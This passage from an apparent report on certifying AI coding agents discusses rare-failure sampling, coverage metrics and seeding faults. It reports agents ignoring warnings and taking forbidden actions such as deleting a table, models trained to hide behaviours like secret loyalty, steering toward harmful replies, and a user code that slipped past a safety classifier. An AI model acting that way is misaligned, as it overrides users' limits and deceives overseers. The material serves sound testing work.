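A coding agent can accumulate evidence much faster than a car. If customers run 100,000 sessions a day, 30,000 sessions take about seven hours, and grading them is the main constraint. But the 3 billion sessions needed for a limit of 1 in a billion would take 82 years. Ignored warnings are harder to count than crashes, because an agent may ignore a warning without anyone noticing. Someone usually notices a crash, and American regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated vehicles.

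### Harm, safeguards and changing users

Live sampling exposes users to failures before the company can count them. Waymo, for example, obtained its evidence by putting cars on public roads. Suppose a new release violates warnings in 1 session in 1,000, ten times the limit, and the company grades each day's 100,000 sessions the next morning. About 100 violations will have reached users before the first results arrive. Giving the release only 1% of traffic cuts this to about one violation a day, but collecting 30,000 sessions then takes a month. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, with rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates.

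Safeguards can hide what the agent would have done without them, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a permission check stops the coding agent from deleting a table, the table is intact at the end of the session even though the agent tried to delete it despite the warning. A sample of such sessions supports a certificate for the agent with the check switched on, but it is poor evidence for a customer who switches the check off. Counting blocked attempts helps, but if the session ends at the block, the company doesn't learn what the agent would have done next.

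Live results are also a poor basis for comparing releases, because users and their tasks change. Suppose 5% of sessions with release 4.2 contain a warning, and the agent ignores 1 in 1,000 of these warnings. With release 4.3, the agent ignores only 1 in 1,250, but customers give it riskier work, so 10% of sessions contain a warning. The violation rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000 sessions, even though the agent ignores a smaller share of warnings.

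The company can avoid this by assigning sessions to the two releases at random during the same period. It would need about 470,000 sessions for each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Most sessions in an ordinary sample contain no warning, so grading them costs money and adds little information. Suppose a search program can find every session with a warning. If these make up 1 session in 20, as before, the limit for them is 1 in 500, and the company needs only 1,500 clean sessions with warnings, instead of 30,000 clean sessions from an ordinary sample. The weakness of this method is that the sample leaves out any session whose warning the program misses.

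Importance sampling is a more general version of this idea. The tester draws cases from a distribution Q in which failures are more common than in the real distribution P, and then corrects for the difference by weighting each result:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum over all n cases of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if case x is a failure and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of customer A, 0.5% of sessions had a warning deep in a build log, and the agent ignored 1 in 20 of these warnings, so the violation rate was 2.5 in 10,000 sessions. In an ordinary sample of 2,000 sessions, the company would have a 61% chance of seeing no violations.

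Now suppose the company draws half of its 2,000 sessions from those with build-log warnings and half from the rest. The weight is 0.5% / 50% = 0.01 for a build-log session and 99.5% / 50% = 1.99 for any other. The company finds about 50 violations among the build-log sessions, so it estimates a violation rate of 50 × 0.01 / 2,000, or 2.5 in 10,000. An ordinary sample would have to contain about 200,000 sessions to be as precise.

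This precision applies only to failures the company expected. One violation among the other 1,000 sessions would add 1.99 / 2,000 to the estimate, or about 10 in 10,000, which is four times the original figure. If the company finds no violations there, the zero-failure bound still applies, and the company can only conclude that the rate in those sessions is below about 0.3%.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, advises testers to keep drawing part of the sample from ordinary operation as a partial remedy. If half of the sample is ordinary, no weight can exceed 2. Without this precaution, an unexpected failure could have a weight in the thousands and determine the whole estimate.

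The method comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026). In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, they derived an upper confidence limit for weighted results that holds for finite samples. They tried it on simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, and DNV reports that it gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling in both. DNV acknowledges that the limit is valid only if the simulator is accurate and the testers know the distribution of ordinary operating conditions. A coding company would find it much harder to write down a distribution of user requests than one of vehicle speeds and distances.

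### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token. They studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using three tiny models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of input, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

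Importance sampling, with a search for inputs that favoured the target token, performed best. Wu and Hilton also fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail, which was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling depends on the search finding some failures. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate.

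*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports the same weakness on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, but fitting that formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

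Extrapolating from activations avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu proposed dividing a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give an event a probability of 1 in a million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens and included some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how they scored errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation from activations did better because of its upward bias. A certifier would probably prefer that bias too, since customers may rely on a limit that is too low.

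All of this work concerned single tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. Sampling only one reply per prompt can be very misleading. When the team sampled one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

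To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushed it towards harmful replies. They sampled from this version and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is less reliable for the rarest replies, because even 10,000 ordinary samples measure their probability poorly.

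The probabilities depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. So a precise estimate for one wording of a warning would be weak evidence about other wordings.

The method needs access to the model's parameters, which an outside certifier may not have. It also relies on a fallible grader, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. In a long agent session, each step multiplies the session's statistical weight by another probability ratio. If each of 40 actions is 20% less likely under the original model, the weight shrinks by a factor of about 7,500. A few sessions with large weights could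 then dominate the estimate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A company may also want to know how likely the riskiest prompt will be to produce an unwanted behaviour once the company has many more users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. The method uses a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, if q is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, −ln(−ln q) rises linearly with ln n.

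For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 causes a violation in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so in 1 of 1,000. Continuing the line gives a violation probability of about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. A large deployment could therefore include a prompt that causes violations fairly often, even if the test contained no prompt like it.

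Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

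Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful replies. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5. That experiment covered only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt. Samples of that size can't measure very small probabilities, so the results may not apply to rarer behaviours.

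The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model, or customers who find new uses for it, would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, so their results are little help to a company forecasting 100 million sessions from 1,000.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the coding company can feasibly judge 30,000 ordinary sessions, which requires fewer assumptions than the forecasting method. It could still use forecasting before release to find the warnings the agent is most likely to ignore.

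## How is coverage measured against requirements, hazards and situations?

Coverage is the share of a stated set that a suite exercises, so the same suite's coverage can vary widely with the set chosen. In the earlier example, the company's 500 episodes put every warning in a user message or a file, but some customers' sessions also contain warnings deep in build logs, the only place where the agent fails. The suite covers 100% of the set if the set is the single rule "heed explicit warnings", but only two thirds if it is the three places where warnings appear.

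### Requirements

One natural set to measure coverage against is the list of rules that the system has to follow. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) calls such a list a behaviour contract. It states what an agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back or pass the decision to a person. Every rule has a permanent number, and every test scenario lists the rules it tests. A program can then check that each rule has at least one scenario and one automatic grader. For the coding agent, a short contract might look like this.

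| Rule | Episode that tests it |
|---|---|
| R1. Take no action that the user has forbidden | The user rules out changes to the production database, then asks for a quick fix to a slow query |
| R2. Leave a file alone if its header forbids manual edits | The shortest fix for a failing build is in such a file |
| R3. Stop and ask when command output warns of data loss | A migration tool prints a warning before its last step |
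| R4. Carry on once the user has withdrawn a warning | The user forbids a deletion, then approves it two turns later |

These four episodes give 100% requirement coverage. But if the R3 episode shows its warning in ten lines of output, it provides little evidence about a warning on line 4,000. Song's method requires a mix of ordinary, borderline and hostile scenarios, plus some in which evidence is missing or a service is down. Even if the company wrote one of each for every rule, its 16 episodes might not include a long build log.

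Song therefore treats full coverage as provisional. After release, the team compares each live run with the contract and the scenarios. If a rule applies to a run that no scenario resembles, the team writes a new scenario. If no rule applies, the contract has a gap. Song illustrates the method with worked cases but did not test it in a controlled experiment, so it remains unclear whether suites built this way find more failures.

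Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, measured requirement coverage. They generated test scenarios from an industry ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. Their method calls for at least two scenarios per regulation, one in which the agent should apply the regulation and one in which it should detect a breach. If a regulation contains a number, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the United States, the method adds scenarios just above and below that number.

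They compared the suites generated from the ontology with others that a language model had generated from less information. They measured coverage against a list of 125 requirements from laws and regulations, 25 for each of five combinations of industry and country. Suites from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements on average, compared with 33.1% for suites that crossed invented user personas with types of scenario. Suites generated from only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, and those generated from loose passages of the ontology covered about 45%. The differences between the last two results and the ontology's were too small to rule out chance.

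Each suite contained 30 scenarios for 25 requirements, yet even the best method left about half the requirements untested. Tuan and Sanyal propose that a certificate require 95% coverage, which none of their methods approached. A language model judged which requirements each scenario tested. One of the two researchers designed both the ontology and the checklist, so an independent checklist could give different figures.

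Official guidance can be much less specific. The Australian government's *Statement 27*, on testing AI systems for specified behaviour, requires agencies to have people verify that the test design is complete, but sets no measure of completeness.

### Hazards

A company can also start from the harm it wants to prevent. Qu and colleagues drew their 24 kinds of unauthorised action from security and risk guidance, production incidents, earlier research on coding assistants and their own exploratory runs. They combined each kind with five forms of consent: the user explicitly allows the action, implicitly allows it, explicitly forbids it, implicitly forbids it, or says nothing. This gives 120 cells. For the warning example, the 24 cells in which the user explicitly forbids the action matter most.

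One episode in each cell would give 100% hazard coverage but little evidence about any cell. Qu and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 15 runs for each kind of action. Across 24 kinds, that takes up 360 of the 500 runs each system received, leaving 140 that could go to the cells with the most failures. Fifteen independent runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 18%, at 95% confidence. The minimum also applies to each kind of action as a whole, so it does not guarantee several runs for every form of consent.

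The cells leave out conditions that may matter more than the ones they include. Qu and colleagues wrote at least 30 phrasings of each form of consent and placed them in the user's prompt, project documents, issue descriptions, templates for proposed changes and code comments, but not in build logs. A suite could cover all 120 cells and still miss the failure that would make the certificate false for customer A.

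Incident records help a company choose what to add because they describe failures that actually happened. Qu and colleagues used them to classify six of their 24 kinds as common, eight as medium-frequency and ten as rare. But incident records over-represent harm that someone noticed, so they probably miss many ignored warnings.

### Combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. An agent might heed build-log warnings when the user has time, and other warnings when the user is in a hurry, but ignore build-log warnings when the user is in a hurry. Ten conditions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, which may be too many to run repeatedly in full environments. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of a few conditions at a time.

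Six episodes are enough to cover every pair among ten such conditions:

| Condition | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Ep. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is in a build log | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| Agent has production passwords | – | on | on | – | on | – |
| Forbidden step is the quickest | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| Project's own tests are failing | – | on | – | on | on | – |
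| Another file contradicts the warning | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| User says the job is urgent | – | on | – | – | on | on |
| Over 50 steps since the warning | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| Warning is not in English | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| User approved an earlier risky step | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| Another agent delegated the job | – | – | – | on | on | on |

Every condition is off in episode 1 and on in exactly three of the other five, and no two conditions are on in the same three. Any two conditions are both off in episode 1. They are both on in at least one other episode, because two groups of three chosen from five must overlap. Each is also on in an episode where the other is off, because the two groups differ. All four combinations therefore occur for each of the 45 pairs.

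Coverage of three-way combinations is much lower. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight combinations, which makes 960. Each episode covers one combination from each group, so six episodes can cover at most 6 × 120 = 720. The six in the table cover only 660, because some repeat a combination. For example, no episode has a build-log warning, an urgent job and more than 50 steps since the warning, even though each pair of these conditions occurs together in at least one episode. A company could therefore correctly report "100% pairwise coverage" without ever having tested that situation.

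*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a set of 13 tests that covers all 960 combinations. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of conditions combined. Increasing the size of the combinations therefore adds many more tests than increasing the number of conditions. In the guide's example of a smartphone app with 172,800 possible configurations, 29 tests cover all pairs, 137 all triples, 625 all four-way combinations and 9,168 all six-way ones.

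### When is it safe to stop at pairs or triples?

NIST has evidence on how many conditions must combine to trigger failures in ordinary software. In a NASA database application, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Other applications showed a similar pattern, reaching 100% at four to six conditions. However, a NIST guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance.

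In conventional code, this pattern has a plausible explanation. A program might contain a faulty line that runs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so a test has to meet both conditions to reach it. Faults that depend on many such conditions are rarer. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) closely reproduced the observed pattern with a model based on how branch conditions are distributed in code and how many combinations testers have already seen.

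A language model's answer can depend on the whole input at once rather than on a short series of branches like these, so the explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern. A covering set is also reliable only if one test of a bad combination will reveal the fault. An ordinary program usually fails every time it reaches a faulty line, but the agent in the earlier example ignores build-log warnings only one time in 20.

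The closest experimental evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) degraded the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 40 versions with a single change and 400 with one change to the image and one to the text. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" with both changes.

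Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly both in their original form and with each change made alone. When changes were combined, the models got 26% to 29% of these questions wrong in at least one version. Only about one in 200 combined tests failed, so an average score would have hidden how many questions were vulnerable. About 90% of the failures recurred when the failed tests were repeated, so random variation is unlikely to explain them.

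Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combined tests for each question. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found in the two Qwen models.

| Choice of 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% to 44% |
| Covering all pairs | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke three other models | About 80% |

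Covering pairs worked better than choosing tests at random, but it missed almost half of the vulnerable questions and did worse than trying the strongest changes. The number of tests needed to cover all pairs depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors. Wan and Wang used four factors: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. If they had instead counted each of the 20 altered images as one value of a single factor, and done the same for the text, covering every pair would have required all 400 tests.

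These were small open models answering single questions, so the percentages may not apply to a coding agent. Other studies of machine learning give mixed results. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found that combinatorial coverage correlated with test error on handwritten digits. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected tests for an object detector by covering two-, three- and four-way combinations, and none of the selections reproduced the developer's quality figures. This is unsurprising because covering sets, like other hand-picked tests, do not reflect how often situations occur, though they could still be good at finding faults.

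According to *TestifAI* (2026), deep-learning researchers have mainly used combinatorial methods to obtain varied inputs, and have not tried to predict how the model will behave under untested combinations. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of testing for language-model applications, includes four-way combinations as a comparison method because full coverage was infeasible.

None of these results justifies treating coverage of all pairs or triples as sufficient for a language model. The coding company could still use the 13 episodes that cover all triples as a minimum, run each many times, and use the rest of its testing budget on combinations where earlier releases failed. Wan and Wang's results support that last step, because other models' failures best predicted where a new model would fail.

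### Driving scenarios and parameter ranges

Engineers of self-driving cars usually define the set through an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the car is supposed to work. It may limit the types of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. NIST (2022) lists lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals and road markings among the conditions that such a car must handle, and argues that testers need to measure how well their tests cover them. NIST also offers a tool that shows which combinations of conditions an existing set of tests includes and which are missing. This is useful for suites that were not designed as covering sets. The coding company could label its 500 episodes with the ten conditions in the table above and find out which triples never occur.

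For the coding agent, the equivalent of a design domain is the part of the certificate that lists its tools, permissions and types of repository. Adding permission to run commands on live servers, for example, would increase the number of situations the agent could face, so an unchanged test suite would cover a smaller share of them.

Many driving conditions are continuous quantities, so testers describe a scenario by ranges. In one common scenario, another car moves into the lane ahead. Suppose the gap ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the difference in speed from 0 to 15 metres per second. Dividing these ranges into intervals of 10 metres and 5 metres per second gives 6 × 3 = 18 cells, and 18 tests, one in each cell, cover them all. With intervals of 2 metres and 1 metre per second, there are 30 × 15 = 450 cells, and the same 18 tests cover 4%. Both figures are correct, but the coarse one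 is informative only if the car behaves similarly throughout each cell.

The coding company has the same choice with the number of steps between a warning and the forbidden action. It could divide a range of 1 to 200 steps into "short" and "long" and test each with one episode. If the agent loses track of warnings only after about 150 steps, a "long" episode of 60 steps would miss the failure. A better method would be to test several lengths, find where behaviour starts to change, and use narrower intervals there.

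A database of driving scenarios can also be incomplete in two ways. It may lack scenarios for part of the design domain, such as fog at night, or it may lack a category for something that happens on the road, such as a car reversing out of a junction. Testers can find the first kind of gap by checking the database against the written domain, but to find the second they have to compare the database with recorded driving. A completeness metric therefore needs to specify which comparison it uses. The coding company would need records of real sessions to make the second comparison.

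### Coverage inside the system

For conventional software, testers often measure how much of the code their tests run. Tests of life-critical aviation software must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. According to training materials from NIST, these measures are unsuitable for neural networks because the code stays the same while the connections and their weights differ. A test can therefore run every line and exercise very little of what the network has learned.

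Neuron coverage is meant to replace code coverage. In its simplest form, it is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. More elaborate versions divide each unit's output into ranges or use groups of units. Its proponents hope that a test suite activating more of the network will also expose more of its errors.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on transformer language models, the family that includes current chatbots. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly, then made small changes to the text. Some changes left the answer correct, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow". Others made the model fail, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne". If neuron coverage responds to errors, adding the inputs that cause failures should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones.

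Adding the failures raised coverage by an average of only 0.28 percentage points more than adding the harmless changes, across 33 configurations of model type and coverage measure. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the inputs were new. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester much.

Coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the correct inputs alone activated every unit of the model BERT, so no further test could raise its coverage. At 0.75, they covered 83%. Neuron coverage did better as a measure of how varied a suite was, so it may help testers notice that their episodes are too similar. The models in the study, including BERT and Llama-2, are much older than current coding agents, and only new experiments could show that the result holds for those. The measure also requires access to the model's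 internals, which a company that rents its model from another developer usually lacks.

For systems made of several agents, a tester can instead count how many of the agents, tools and connections a test suite uses. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that suites not built around this structure could cover much of it without catching a high share of planted faults. A coding agent can open the right file, read the warning and call the right tools, and still take the forbidden action.

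### Seeding faults to test the suite

To check whether its test suite detects failures, a company can add known faults to copies of the agent and run the suite on each copy. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and the share of faulty copies the suite detects is the mutation score. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* cites evidence from ordinary software that this score is a useful proxy for how well a suite detects real faults.

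The previous measures mostly count what the suite contains or which parts of the system it activates. If a bug makes the company's grader pass every episode, the mutation score falls to zero, but requirement, hazard, combinatorial and neuron coverage stay the same. Seeding faults tests the whole process, including the situations, the number of runs and the grader.

For example, suppose one copy ignores warnings in build logs one time in 20. A single build-log episode is enough to count that location as covered, but one run has a 5% chance of exposing the fault. The company would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of exposing it.

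The simplest way to make a faulty copy is to edit the agent's setup. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes changing an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, one at a time. An obvious change to try is deleting the instruction to respect warnings. Some changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should make no difference. These are useful as controls, because without them a suite that failed every agent would get a perfect score.

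Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in their agents' instructions. In one, a bank's agent was told that a loan could be 30 days overdue and still belong to the safest category, when the correct limit was 10 days. The suites generated from the ontology had the highest requirement coverage but caught the fewest faults, 40% compared with 48% to 57% for the other three methods. A language model had classified 55% of the faults as detectable with the ontology suites' scenarios, so many relevant scenarios did not expose the fault when the agent ran.

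The results show that neither measuring requirement coverage nor reading the scenarios is a reliable substitute for running them on faulty agents. They do not show that higher coverage makes a suite worse. When two other models generated the scenarios, the ontology suites caught 51% and 56% of the faults, compared with the judge's predictions of 53% and 40%, so the large shortfall did not recur.

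Training can also build a fault into the model, and this kind of fault is harder to detect than a bad instruction. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

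The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The researchers also tried Petri, an auditing program that develops short written instructions into whole conversations. With transcripts from Petri's standard instructions, the investigator succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less than without them.

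The results for individual behaviours are more useful than that average. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs without Petri's transcripts and in 41 with them. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the number fell from 60 without the transcripts to 37 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited success to its standard instructions, which focus on a narrow range of situations, many of them opportunities for serious sabotage. A company could use results like these to decide which episodes to write next.

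AuditBench tests an investigator that adapts its questions and has to name the behaviour. A fixed suite only has to fail the faulty model, which is easier, but it cannot follow up a suspicious answer. The coding company would therefore need to seed faults to test its own suite. It might train 20 copies of its agent, some to ignore warnings after 150 steps, some to ignore them in build logs and some to ignore them when the user is in a hurry. If the suite caught 16, its mutation score would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%.

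This score can help estimate how many real faults remain only if real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. In that case, if the suite finds 80% of seeded faults and has found eight real ones, there are about ten real faults in total and two remain. AuditBench gives good reason to doubt that condition, because the way the researchers planted a fault changed its detectability by a factor of almost three. The investigator's best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

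Testers also have to invent the faults they seed, and they may choose ones that resemble their existing episodes. Failures that customers found in earlier releases are probably a better source. The company can train such a failure back into a copy of the agent, remove the episode written for that failure, and check whether the remaining episodes catch it.

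## How much of real use does a suite leave out?

A suite that catches every seeded fault may still lack episodes for situations that customers meet every day. The company can look for these gaps once it has real sessions, even if they come from an earlier release. It draws sessions at random and finds the closest episode to each one. The uncovered share is the fraction of sampled sessions that have no episode close enough.

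### Matching by category

The simplest way to match sessions to episodes is to sort both into the same categories. A session is uncovered if the suite has no episode in its category. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) used this method to sort 14,603 real coding sessions from June and July 2026 and 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a family of tests in which agents resolve issues from real software projects. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but 13.8% of the sessions with a task label. All the SWE-bench tasks were programming, compared with 53.1% of the labelled sessions.

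Shi and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' category shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. The uncovered share cannot exceed this distance, because each category missing from the suite adds its whole share of real use to the distance. For SWE-bench, the distance ranged from 0.23 when tasks were grouped by broad technical field to 0.79 when they were grouped by detailed task type.

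For the broad type of task, the distance was 0.72. SWE-bench has tasks in only one category, so this means it left 72% of the coding sessions uncovered. But that share includes the 48% of sessions that had no task label. If those were all programming, the uncovered share would be 24%.

The answer also depends on who defines the categories. *SWE-Compass* (2025) classes all 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro as bug fixing. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, class 39.1% of the same tasks as bug fixes and 54.7% as new features. They also collected about 14,000 messages from users of JetBrains programming tools, and 18.9% of these asked for new features. SWE-bench Pro leaves out all of those requests under the *SWE-Compass* labels, but not under theirs. Even with one set of definitions, the three language models that Slinko and colleagues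 used as labellers agreed on only 76.1% of labels.

These categories would not help much with the warning example, because a suite could match real use on every type of task and still contain no warning in a build log. The company needs categories based on whatever might change how the agent treats a warning, such as the ten conditions in the earlier table.

### Matching by text similarity

The company can use embeddings instead of defining categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The company embeds every session and test episode, finds the episode most similar to each session, and counts the session as covered if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

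| Lowest similarity that counts as a match | Sessions without a match |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |

A company that chooses the threshold after seeing this table can report almost any coverage. A better method is to run the agent on pairs of episodes at each level of similarity, find the level below which behaviour in one episode no longer predicts behaviour in the other, and set the threshold there before looking at the sessions.

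The choice of text to embed matters too. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with 24 simulated ones. Embeddings of the raw conversations made every simulated user look close to the real ones, because the conversations shared words and subject matter. Large gaps appeared when the embedded text instead described how users behaved, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. Similarly, two sessions about database migrations may have almost the same embedding even though only one contains a warning. The company should probably embed a short description of the warning, the forbidden action and what happened between them.

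Mehri and colleagues grouped the embeddings into clusters, and their ranking of the simulated users barely changed as the number of clusters varied from 50 to 2,000. This gives some support for using the method to compare two suites. But a certificate depends on how large a share of real use the suite leaves out, and that estimate could still change with the number of clusters even if the ranking doesn't.

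### Safety benchmarks and real conversations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A second measure, based on the words used, gave 0.18 and 0.057.

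Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the benchmarks are about harm and real queries are about everything. The figures are also averages over all pairs, so they can't be used to work out what share of real queries has no close match in the benchmarks. Kaur points out that the sample represents ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

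*Intent Laundering* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the resemblance. The same two benchmarks are full of phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "commit identity theft", but even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write so openly. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing such phrases could pass the benchmarks and still help a wrongdoer who leaves them out.

Real users can also be less explicit than test writers expect. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers. Every model they tested scored close to 100% on two of four published test sets. Yet among 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed three that involved self-harm and in which Ash offered no crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal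 thoughts, and Ash's safety classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

Benchmarks for other purposes have similar gaps. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks emphasise scientific knowledge and fact lookup, while users more often want knowledge they can apply. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations and found that the tasks focus on programming far more than human work does. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found that it was unclear how to deal with threats to a benchmark's validity outside the test.

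All these comparisons also depend on the sample of real use. *WildChat* (2024), by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of its English conversations, 61.9% were for writing help and only 6.7% for coding. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes WildChat's skew as difficult or impossible to quantify, because companies keep most such data private. WildChat is also ageing. When Sheahan and Carroll used it to predict current behaviour in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), their errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related failures than for others.

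*SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, would give the coding company a closer substitute. It contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. But Slinko and colleagues found that long sessions from this and two other public collections differed visibly from JetBrains sessions and from one another in the types of request and their order, so the company should use its own customers' sessions if it can.

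### What the uncovered share does to a certificate

The formula for prevalence from the start can be split into situations that the suite covers and situations that it doesn't. With p_k and f_k again the frequency and failure rate of situation k, let u be the uncovered share and f_u the unknown failure rate in the uncovered sessions. Then

overall failure rate = (sum of p_k × f_k over covered situations) + u × f_u

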